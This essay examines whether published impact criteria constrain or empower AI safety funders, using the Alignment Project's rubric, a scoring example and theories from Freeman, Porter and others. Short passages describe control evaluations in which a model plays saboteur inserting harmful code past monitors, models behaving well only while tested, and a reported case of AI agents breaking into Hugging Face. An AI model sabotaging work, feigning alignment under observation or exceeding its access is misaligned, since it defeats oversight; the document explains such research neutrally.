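# Do written impact criteria constrain or empower the funders of AI safety research?

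## How AI safety research is funded, and what an impact criterion is

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. AI companies do some of this research themselves. Much of the rest depends on grants, and a handful of philanthropic funders supply most of the grant money.

Some funders of AI safety research publish written impact criteria, which state what they count as expected impact and how they judge a proposal against it. Others practise trusted-adviser funding, in which they rely mainly on the judgement of people they trust, often with personal references and without a published standard. People in the field disagree about whether written criteria constrain a funder or give it more power, and both views are plausible.

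A heterodox researcher is one whose agenda departs from the approaches that get most of the money at the time. If a large funder publishes a list of the work it values and her topic is missing, she may rewrite her proposal to fit, or give up. If a hundred others do the same, the field drifts towards the funder's list without the funder having rejected anybody. If the funder instead publishes nothing and asks five people it trusts, she may be turned down because none of them has heard of her or one of them thinks little of her, and the polite refusal will give her nothing to argue against. A published standard would at least let her reply that her proposal does what the funder said it wanted. Both effects could be true of the same funder, because influencing what researchers propose is different from deciding which proposals to fund.

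### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety research. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient employs grantmakers, who investigate proposals and recommend or decide how to grant other people's money. It issues requests for proposals, which are public calls that describe the work it wants and how to apply. It also does a good deal of active grantmaking, which means finding or creating projects instead of judging applications that arrive.

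The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It delegates much of the decision to outside evaluators called recommenders and combines their preferences through a procedure called the S-Process. The Long-Term Future Fund is far smaller. It typically grants $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and its managers judge applications as they come in. Longview Philanthropy mainly investigates funding opportunities and recommends them to wealthy donors, but it also runs some funds of its own.

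Governments also fund some AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute supports outside researchers through its Alignment Project, and the US National Science Foundation has funded research on safe learning systems. Public agencies must follow rules on fairness and record-keeping that mostly don't apply to private foundations.

These funders differ greatly in size. Coefficient gave AI safety over $400 million in 2025, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. In the same year, Longview gave roughly $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $3 million. A researcher who disagrees with Coefficient about what matters can apply to other funders, but they have much less money.

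### Theories of impact

A theory of impact, or theory of change, describes the steps by which a piece of research would reduce risk from AI. An impact criterion is a funder's statement of how it will judge such a theory: which end results count, what evidence it wants for each step, and how it weighs a small chance of a large effect.

Control evaluations are an empirical example, and one of 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the technical AI safety work it wanted to fund. Researchers assume that a capable model may be trying to sabotage its tasks, and they test whether the safeguards around it would still hold. One team plays the saboteur, for instance by having a model slip harmful code into its output, while another designs the monitoring. The researchers then measure how often the attacks get through and how much useful work the monitored model still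 does. For this to reduce risk, the experiments must first find safeguards that work, and an AI company must adopt them. Later a real model must attempt something harmful, the safeguards must catch it, and the company must respond sensibly. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the team playing the saboteur may be less cunning than a future model, or the company may decide that monitoring costs too much.

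Open Philanthropy also listed the theoretical study of inductive biases. An inductive bias is the tendency of a training process to settle on one solution when several would fit the training data equally well. It matters for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, because a model that shares its developers' goals could behave identically in training to one that behaves well only while it expects to be tested. A good theory would predict which of the two a training method tends to produce, so developers could choose a method that favours the first. This research needs fewer steps to have an impact than control evaluations do, but the first step is much harder, because researchers must develop a theory that holds for systems far messier than the ones they can analyse.

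The guide is part of Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which gave two motivations, one about safety techniques for AI agents near human level and one about techniques that could scale to superintelligence. A control evaluation fits the first better, and a theory of inductive biases could serve either. A funder that cares mostly about the next few years and one that cares mostly about superintelligence could agree on every technical point in these two proposals and still rank them in opposite order.

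An AI catastrophe would happen once or not at all, so nobody can settle such a disagreement by waiting to see who was right, at least not in the way that is possible in global health. For example, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes a $62.6 million grant to distribute more than 16 million insecticide-treated bed nets in Nigeria. People can count the nets and compare malaria rates in districts with and without them.

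Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a research programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight million lives in expectation. The probability of no catastrophe is 90.1 percent if the programme works and 90 percent if it does nothing, so observing no catastrophe favours the hypothesis that the programme worked by a factor of about 1.001. A catastrophe would be almost equally weak evidence that it did nothing (9.9 percent against 10). The programme could be one of the best uses of money in history, but its funder could learn practically nothing about its value from the final outcome.

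So funders look at earlier steps in the chain, which they can observe. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, recounts that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the company brought in outside groups, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. This is decent evidence that the grant paid for something people needed, but it doesn't show how much danger the grant removed.

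According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient wants each dollar it spends on global health and wellbeing to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. It does not apply that number to AI safety. There, grantmakers mostly use personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants, and they keep rough calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. A written criterion for AI safety therefore has to be a standard for assessing arguments and early signs of success, which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it.

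### Four powers of a funder

"Power" in this dispute covers at least four things, and written criteria affect each of them differently.

A funder decides what counts as impact before anyone applies. In the guide to its 2025 funding call, Open Philanthropy put a star on its favourite topics, including control evaluations, and a dagger on topics for which it would set a high bar. The daggered topics included "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI. Researchers could see which topics the funder preferred and shift their work towards them if they wanted money. Publishing these preferences doesn't reduce the funder's power and may well increase it, because they now reach people the funder has never met.

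Someone has to decide whether a proposal meets the standard. The funder's discretion, its freedom to decide a case without being bound by a stated rule, can be wide even when the standard is public. Much of the judgement is about people. 80,000 Hours reports that grantmakers often say they doubt an applicant "would come across well on Capitol Hill". It also poses the case of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but who has since had anger management training. Few published criteria would settle whether the grantmaker should still mark that proposal down.

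A funder can turn down work that meets its criteria or fund work that doesn't. Donors can also overrule the grantmakers they employ. As an example of the constraints on grantmakers, 80,000 Hours cites Good Ventures' decision to stop funding some of the sub-causes that Coefficient had been supporting. If a funder publishes its criteria, people who can compare them with its grants can see when it departs from them. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a change of mind from any other decision.

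**Declining to explain.** An applicant who is refused without reasons cannot tell which of the other powers the funder used. The refusal may not reflect a judgement on the proposal. One former Coefficient grantmaker regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough fail, or wait too long, because there weren't enough staff to evaluate them. The applicant can't distinguish that kind of refusal from one caused by a bad idea or a lukewarm reference. Funders have reasons not to explain, since grantmakers hear things in confidence and writing explanations takes time that could go to other proposals. Some still disclose a fair amount. Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has published reports on its decisions.

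Critics of written criteria worry mostly about the funder's power to choose the standard. Defenders of the criteria are thinking of the other three powers, over which a public text gives outsiders some leverage. How much leverage depends partly on whether the funder applies the criteria to every proposal and whether anyone independent can review the result.

Funders range from those that rely on written criteria to those that rely on trusted advisers. At one end would be an agency that scores every application on a published rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each, and funds the highest scorers first. At the other end would be a donor who asks a friend what to fund. Most funders fall somewhere in between. Coefficient Giving can publish a detailed call for proposals and still rely on its grantmakers' judgment of the applicant. It looks for founders through its own contacts and through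 *Project Tailwind*, an open call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes open applications and then relies on recommenders it has selected. A funder can also move along this range without changing its criteria. For example, Coefficient Giving paused its call for AI governance proposals in 2026, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

### The people and the money

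Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026, and 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

Very few people direct this money. The same former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 people if programme leaders and advisers are included. The grantmaker spent twenty minutes on the estimate, had low confidence in it, and was arguing that more people should take up the job. But even if it is off by a factor of two, the group is small. A billion dollars a year spread over 30 to 60 people is $17 million to $33 million each, and a single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects. Such a small group has obvious reasons to use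 a rubric that sorts applications quickly, and to rely on a trusted colleague's word instead of reading them.

Far more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the listing price. The pledge covers charity in general, and Pollard found it unclear which causes the new donors will favour. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. About half of the employees are in a programme that matches their equity donations with company money, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

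The fund in that headline is not a new source of safety grants, though it could easily be mistaken for one. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. Anthropic said it houses its AI safety research inside the company, and gave AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address.

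The other large pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns 26 percent of it. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, used a valuation of $850 billion and got about $220 billion. She added $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees, for a total of $370 billion, and assumed that the donors would want to spend a tenth of it each year, or $37 billion. If valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15 percent, annual spending would be closer to $100 billion.

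Ransohoff's inputs have already changed. She assumed that the founders held 13 percent of Anthropic, at a valuation of $900 billion. Their stake was worth $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that they held a little over 9 percent of a much more valuable company. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gives similar totals of perhaps $400 billion in assets, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, and about $40 billion a year, in the interview that Stan describes. He was responding to Ransohoff's essay in the Asterisk piece, so his numbers are probably not an independent check on hers.

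These totals cover every cause. If 3 percent of Ransohoff's lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion a year, roughly equivalent to adding another Coefficient, but nobody knows whether the share will be 0.3, 3 or 20 percent. Coefficient's own faster spending is also going to other causes. With Good Ventures, it has committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes for 2026 to 2028, according to Reid. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth, Pollard reports. If he is right, heterodox researchers will have more donors to approach, many with no record of how they choose what to fund.

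Funding also depends on the value of the companies whose products the research is meant to make safe. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed too. One person he consulted thought a 10 percent chance was, if anything, too low. In such a crash, funders would lack the money to support even proposals that met every published criterion.

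## Theoretical arguments for and against binding a funder with written criteria

A private foundation can usually ignore its own published criteria. Nobody has a legal right to its money, and a rejected applicant generally can't sue over a grant that went to a weaker proposal. People who think written criteria constrain a funder therefore have to explain how a text the funder wrote, and could rewrite at any time, would change what it does. The best explanations come from writing about feminist groups, the US Army's engineers and government agencies rather than foundations.

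### Why criteria might constrain a funder

Many groups in the US women's liberation movement prided themselves on having no leaders and no formal rules. The activist Jo Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that these groups had rules anyway, which only a few members knew. Friends consulted each other on decisions, so they had more influence than women outside the friendship. Freeman called such friends an elite but insisted that they were not conspirators. Women got into the elite because of their background, personality or free time, not their competence or dedication to feminism. In the early days they usually had to be married, and in many cities married to a man of the New Left, because those men had mailing lists, printing presses and contacts. A newcomer's best strategy was to befriend a respected insider.

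Funding through trusted advisers can work the same way. A researcher with a full-time job in a distant city has few chances to meet the five people a funder asks for advice. Freeman thought formal procedures helped overworked people by letting them take part without first spending months making friends.

Her claim for formal rules was modest. She thought written rules usually leave the informal structure standing, but keep it from having complete control and give other people "some means of attacking it". She pointed to earlier women's movements, which had pushed institutions to formalise how they selected people so that women could confront their exclusion directly. The male networks still discriminated, but with more difficulty. Similarly, a defender of written impact criteria needs to claim only that they make it more awkward to fund a friend's weak proposal over a stranger's good one,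 even if grantmakers still prefer their friends.

Freeman also conceded that a well-organised elite can design the formal structure to keep itself in charge, in which case the structure changes little about how the elite operates. If a funder asks its usual advisers to draft its criteria, they will probably describe research like their own. Freeman thought outsiders could still mount a formal challenge, but she was writing about groups whose members could choose who held authority. Grant applicants can use published criteria to argue with a funder, but they don't choose its grantmakers.

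Cathy Levine rejected Freeman's whole approach in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the magazine *Black Rose*. She thought that small groups of people who trust one another resist elitism better than formal structures do. Her argument has some merit for funders, since five advisers who have argued for years may know each other's biases and correct for them in a way that no form could. But this helps people inside the group much more than applicants outside it.

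Freeman explains why outsiders would want written rules, but not why insiders would accept them. The historian Theodore Porter proposed an answer in his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restated it in the article *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), where he argued that experts accept strict, impersonal rules mostly when they face distrust from outsiders.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The Corps long justified its projects with loose calculations that congressional committees seldom questioned, because their members wanted projects for their own districts. Then a 1936 law required the benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its costs, and opponents began to use this standard against the Corps. Electricity companies, which resented competition from public dams, argued that it had exaggerated the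 benefits by ignoring how power use varies through the day. Railway companies, which resented canals, made it explain its freight forecasts and interest-rate assumptions. The opponents won few of these disputes, but the Corps had to spell out its methods in ever more detail and found its discretion hard to defend.

A fight between the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation did more damage. Both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and their different methods of counting benefits produced contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open conflict lasted more than a decade. A uniform method seemed to be the only way to avoid a repeat, though both agencies would have to give up some autonomy to follow it.

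This shows that people can turn a standard against the institution that uses it, even when they lose most of the disputes. But the railways had money, expert staff and access to congressional hearings. A heterodox AI safety researcher has none of these, and no legislature supervises the foundation that turned her down. Porter's argument also implies that a funder will resist binding rules if the people who matter to it already trust it. Hagendijk's review of Porter's book contrasts 19th-century British actuaries, who resisted pressure to make their criteria explicit, with 20th-century American accountants, who failed to. Porter thought the accountants lost because their profession was weak and exposed. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have relied on its judgement for years, looks more like the actuaries. A funder that has to win over newly rich donors from Anthropic may be more like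 the accountants.

Rules can also shift power within an institution. Porter notes that standardised tests gave school administrators more power over teachers, and that statistical rules for drug trials gave regulators more power over doctors. A foundation's rubric could similarly constrain the grantmaker who reads the proposals while giving the chief executive more control. An applicant might care about this shift only if the grantmaker was the one person at the foundation who understood her work.

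Administrative law offers a third mechanism, a duty to give reasons. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency to briefly state its grounds when it denies a written request. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and judges impose one in many situations. These duties bind public bodies, so a private foundation would have to adopt one voluntarily.

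Reasons constrain a decision-maker partly because they apply to more than one case. If a funder rejects a theoretical proposal because it would produce no results within a year, then supports a different two-year theory project, the first applicant can ask what made that project different. Reasons also expose plain mistakes. If a grantmaker says that a proposal has no plan for getting computing power, the applicant can point to the page with the plan. Reasons also limit how a decision can be defended later. US courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't win by inventing better ones afterward.

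A grantmaker who must give reasons can give a false one, such as writing that a project isn't feasible when he distrusts the applicant because of something he heard in confidence. Even an honest grantmaker may start to prefer proposals that are easy to defend in writing, and a project with an ordinary method and a clear timetable is easier to defend than a strange one with a small chance of enormous value. This is a serious problem for the hope that a duty to give reasons will help heterodox researchers. A funder could reduce it by explaining only its rejections, or by accepting "we thought this was a long shot worth taking" as a sufficient reason for a grant.

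### Five conditions

Together these arguments suggest five conditions that written criteria must meet in order to bind a funder:

- The funder publishes the criteria beforehand. If it settles them after reading the applications, it can choose whichever ones favour the people it already likes, a temptation that psychologists have studied in experiments on committing to criteria in advance.
- The criteria are specific. Porter imagines a tax system that merely asks citizens to pay their fair share, and points out that people would dwell on their hardships and their other contributions to society. A funder that promises only to support "high-impact" work has as much freedom as those taxpayers.
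- The funder applies the criteria to every proposal. In the Kings River dispute, a calculation settled little when a rival agency could use another method. A funder could likewise score strangers on a rubric and make grants to its acquaintances through a separate process.
- The funder discloses its reasons. Otherwise the applicant knows what the funder promised to look for but not what it found.
- Someone independent can review the decision. Porter remarks that rules never enforce themselves, and that it normally takes other experts to determine where someone has broken them.

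Each condition is a matter of degree, and the conditions depend on each other. An independent reviewer with only vague criteria would mostly substitute her own taste for the grantmaker's. If the criteria are detailed but the funder gives no reasons for its decisions, a rejected applicant has to guess which criterion she failed. The conditions concern only whether criteria bind, so a funder could meet all five and still give most of its money to worthless projects by following a bad rubric.

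### A worked example

Suppose a funder scores every proposal from 1 to 5 on relevance, feasibility, novelty and tangible outputs, such as papers or software, and then adds up the weighted scores. The numbers here are invented.

| | Relevance | Feasibility | Novelty | Tangible outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Heterodox proposal | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.7 |
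| Mainstream proposal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.6 |

The heterodox proposal gets 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.7 and narrowly wins. If the funder moves 0.1 of weight from novelty to tangible outputs, so that novelty counts for 0.2 and outputs for 0.3, the heterodox proposal falls to 3.4 and the mainstream one rises to 3.9. A much smaller change would also reverse the ranking. If the funder moves an amount *w* from novelty to outputs, the heterodox proposal's lead becomes 0.1 − 6*w*, which is negative once *w* exceeds about 0.017.

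The funder could get the same winner without changing the weights. If a reviewer gives the heterodox proposal a 4 for novelty instead of a 5, it again falls to 3.4, below the mainstream proposal's 3.6. A one-point cut to its score on any other criterion would also reverse the order. The grant therefore depends on whether an unusual research idea deserves a 4 or a 5 for novelty, which few people could judge with confidence.

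Either change gives the heterodox proposal a total of 3.4, so an applicant who learns only her total can't tell which change the funder made. The table shows what she could detect if the funder made one of these changes without announcing it.

| What the applicant can see | Weight moved from novelty to outputs | Novelty score cut from 5 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | Nothing | Nothing |
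| The published criteria and weights | Nothing, because she has no scores to check | Nothing |
| The weights and her total | A total of 3.4, with no way to tell why | A total of 3.4, with no way to tell why |
| The weights, her total and her four scores | The change itself, because her scores should add up to 3.7 | A 4 for novelty, with correct arithmetic |
| All of these and written reasons | The change itself | A reason for the 4, which she can dispute |
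| All of these and an independent review of the files | The change itself, and whether the funder did the same to others | An earlier 5, if the files contain one, and the novelty scores of similar proposals |

Applicants can easily detect a change in the weights once they have their own scores, but changes in judgement are hard to detect even with written reasons, and may look innocent to a reviewer if nobody recorded an earlier score. Publishing the weights therefore gives a grantmaker who wants to favour someone a reason to do it through the scores. Publication still makes favouritism harder, because the grantmaker may have to explain why one idea counts as novel and a very similar one doesn't.

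### Why criteria might give a funder more power

The funder in this example chose all four criteria and their weights. Under the rubric, an applicant can complain that the funder misapplied them, but not that novelty should count for more. Even if the funder met the five conditions perfectly, this would protect only her right to be judged by the funder's own priorities. Similarly, the US government required the Corps of Engineers to show that a project's benefits exceeded its costs, and a project that passed this test had an official justification that its opponents then had to overcome.

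Defenders of written criteria usually argue that a funder has priorities whether or not it publishes them. If it keeps them private, people close to the funder learn them informally and everyone else has to guess. Publishing them gives applicants more equal access to this information and lets people who disagree with the priorities criticise them in public.

But publishing the criteria also extends the funder's influence, which works mainly through what applicants decide to propose. Suppose the heterodox researcher adds a software package to her plan, which raises her score for outputs from 2 to 4, and drops her strangest idea to make time for it, which lowers her score for novelty from 5 to 4. Her total rises from 3.7 to 3.8. Because she dropped the idea before applying, there is no rejection to appeal. Some such changes improve a proposal, for instance when a researcher realises she had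 no way to tell whether her method worked. Applicants also adapt to unpublished preferences, though applicants without contacts do so badly.

Vague criteria let a funder decide as it likes while appearing to follow a procedure. A score of 2 for feasibility looks like a measurement even when it is based on a hunch. Porter makes a similar point about economists, whom governments involve in important decisions on the assumption that they merely follow rules. He adds that accountants hide many judgements behind calculations that look routine. A rejected applicant may find it harder to argue with a number than with a grantmaker who admits he wasn't convinced. However, a vague criterion can become clearer with use. If a funder explains why it rejected twenty proposals on feasibility, later applicants can work out roughly what it means by the word and notice when it uses it differently.

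More precise criteria are subject to Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in the entry *Goodhart’s Law* in FORRT's open-science glossary). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, all of which could affect a grant rubric.

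Scoring proposals against written criteria can mislead a funder even if nobody changes their behaviour. A proposal with a very high score is probably good, but its reviewers were probably also generous. If random error varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, a funder should expect about half of a top proposal's lead over the average to be error. A very high score can also come from an unusual case where the measure fails. For example, a proposal may be novel because every competent person has seen that the idea is wrong. Acting on the measure causes further problems. Paying for more papers need not produce more insights, even though good insights lead to papers. Applicants can also learn to write whatever scores well. Keeping the weights secret helps only with this last problem, and it prevents applicants from checking how their scores were calculated. AI safety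 grantmakers have nonetheless cited Goodhart's law against a rejected applicant.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewarding measurable work can crowd out other work even when nobody is dishonest. In a simple case of its model, a researcher divides her time between producing papers, which her employer can count, and working on a hard problem, where nobody can measure progress. An hour of either takes the same effort. If the employer pays a bonus for each paper, she spends all her time on papers because only they earn her extra money. If she gets a fixed wage, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide her time as the employer wishes, provided she likes the work enough to do it without a bonus. When the hard problem is essential, the fixed wage is better even if the employer can count papers perfectly.

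A research grant already resembles a fixed wage, since the researcher usually keeps the money whatever she finds. The prospect of another grant acts as the bonus. A funder could weaken this incentive by making longer grants or by giving past outputs little weight, but it would still have to choose among applicants, and paying a fixed wage doesn't help with that choice.

John Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that individually reasonable decisions by researchers and funders leave most of the field working on easy problems. He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to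 help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress. Funders keep supporting him because they can easily see his results but can hardly measure whether they matter for humanity's survival. Had Alice kept going, funders might have stopped supporting her, correctly judging that she had nothing to show.

Wentworth's model would explain why a field neglects hard problems, but it isn't evidence that AI safety has done so. He assumes that it has, and acknowledges that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He also mostly blames recruitment through student clubs, which he thinks bring in too few people with the technical background to make progress on the hard problems.

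His mechanism doesn't require written criteria either. A trusted adviser can also remember Bob's results and have nothing to say about Alice's. The argument counts against rewarding visible progress under any system, and a published rubric at least lets critics see how much weight the funder gives it. But a funder can't just ignore visible results, because they are among the few signs that a researcher isn't fooling herself, especially in a field where the final outcome is almost no evidence of whether a grant worked. Without them, the funder would have to rely more on reputation or on how persuasively people write.

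### When each effect dominates

Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides exactly what the law requires. Lawmakers decide this before people act when they write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge or official decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use because drivers have to predict what a judge will think and the judge has to work it out each time. Rules are therefore worth the extra effort when many similar cases will arise.

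The same reasoning applies to grants. Suppose precise criteria take 300 hours to write and save applicants and reviewers a combined two hours per proposal. The time saved equals the time spent at 150 proposals. A call that attracts 500 proposals for control evaluations would save 700 hours overall, while one that attracts 20 unusual ideas for aligning superintelligence would lose 260. The unusual ideas would probably also fit the criteria badly, since whoever wrote the criteria couldn't have known what to expect.

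Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because they can more easily find out what it requires. Precise grant criteria make it easier for applicants to show that a funder broke its word, but they also make it easier for the funder to change what applicants propose. To get the first effect with less of the second, a funder could set precise rules for its procedure without listing the research it prefers. For example, it could commit to having two people read each proposal, disclosing conflicts of interest and explaining each refusal.

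Whether anyone can enforce such commitments depends on who knows enough to check them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent investigate a set of projects that look identical at first. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is higher the more their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

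*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her own effort.

The agent has no formal authority, but he effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* and *e* are the probabilities that the principal and the agent, respectively, are informed. In a foundation, the principal might be the director who approves the rubric and the agent the grantmaker who scores the proposals. When the director checks more closely, the grantmaker has less control and less incentive to investigate, since she will overrule him more often. Suppose that *e* = 0.9(1 − *E*). If the director is informed about 10 percent of cases, the grantmaker effectively decides 73 percent, and in the other 17 percent neither knows enough to fund anything. If she is informed about half, he decides only 22.5 percent, and the share that neither understands rises to 27.5 percent. Unorthodox proposals could easily end up in that last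 group, because they take more work to understand.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, and AI safety funders face plenty of both. A director with 100 hours to check 500 scored proposals has 12 minutes for each, and will mostly accept the scores her staff give. Written criteria are likely to constrain her staff most on work that other people can evaluate quickly, such as an experiment with a clear measure of success, and least on abstract theory, where perhaps only a few people could tell whether a low score was fair.

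Aghion and Tirole warn that measuring real authority by how often a superior overrules a subordinate has to allow for self-censorship, since people don't make proposals they expect to be rejected. Rejection rates are a flawed measure of a funder's influence for the same reason. A funder might turn down very few heterodox proposals because heterodox researchers read its criteria, or heard about its preferences from a friend, and never applied. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whose favour people in an organisation seek. If applicants to a funder with a detailed public rubric still spend their time trying to meet one adviser, they probably believe that the adviser matters more than the rubric.

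## What the published criteria of AI safety funders say

Among recent calls for AI safety proposals, the Alignment Project probably came closest to scoring every application on a published rubric. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists, including Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The coalition offered £50,000 to £1 million per project.

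### The Alignment Project

Applicants began with a short expression of interest: 500 words on the problem and their solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. In the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they could read the five questions that reviewers would ask:

- Is the proposal relevant? It should fit the Project's aims and help with its research priorities, fill a gap in knowledge or give policymakers and practitioners something to act on.
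- Is it feasible, with clear objectives, a realistic timetable and some thought about what could go wrong?
- Is it innovative, going beyond "incremental improvements to existing work"?
- Is it actionable? It should have "clear, tangible outputs" and outline "pathways for impact".
- Are the team and the resources it requests likely to deliver?

The fourth question comes closest to an impact criterion. The Institute said the pathways should cover how findings will be "disseminated, shared with key stakeholders, and/or applied in practice". An applicant who takes "and/or" literally could satisfy this with a plan to publish her papers and present them at a workshop, but a stricter reviewer might ask which company would use the result. The Institute gave no weights or scale and didn't explain how to compare a small chance of preventing a disaster with the near-certain delivery of a modest monitoring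 tool.

The UK AI Security Institute left itself more discretion when it answered applicants' questions in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It wrote that applications "must pass all criteria to be successful", so a reviewer could reject an otherwise excellent proposal for one weakness. But when someone asked which of the five criteria usually decided the outcome, the Institute replied that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically". The two answers are compatible if the criteria set a minimum and reviewers use their overall judgement to choose among the proposals that meet it. But the criteria would then explain only the rejections below the minimum, and outsiders can't tell which those were.

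Research sponsors applied the criteria and reviewed the expressions of interest. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on the scope, methods and budget of a full application. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications, to avoid what the Institute called "advocacy bias", and a selection board made the decisions.

This is a sensible safeguard, but it came late in the process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, a shortlist of 101 and 60 grants. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about three in five of those received grants. Of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications, about 700 were rejected before the independent panel saw them. The published timetable also allowed only a week between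 the deadline and the first-stage results. If one reader spent half an hour on each application, the reading would take 400 hours, or a full week's work for ten people.

Critics and defenders of written criteria could both cite the sponsors' work with shortlisted applicants. The Institute reported that its team helped applicants "sharpen their theory of change". A critic would see government researchers privately steering proposals, one applicant at a time, towards their own view of what matters. But applicants also get detailed expert feedback, which outsiders rarely receive, and an applicant who ignored the advice wouldn't face her sponsor on the panel. She could also email the Institute with a concern about the sponsor.

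A sentence near the end of the guidance weakens the rest by letting each funder in the coalition "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The Institute didn't publish those criteria, so a proposal could pass all five tests, impress the panel and still be rejected for an undisclosed reason. The clause could also get a proposal funded if one funder liked something the panel didn't. By the time the Institute announced the grants, the coalition included Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI had supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million total. There is no sign that any AI company used the clause to block a project, and OpenAI may have joined too late to score anything. But a researcher whose agenda assumes that these companies are taking the wrong approach has reason to dislike the clause.

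The requirement that research be actionable didn't exclude theory. One of three projects that the Institute picked to illustrate its range, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Another uses the economics of incentives and information to study how people might control AI systems. However, the three projects belong to professors at Stanford, Yale and MIT and to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, so they are better evidence that the Project would fund unusual ideas from eminent people than from unknown researchers.

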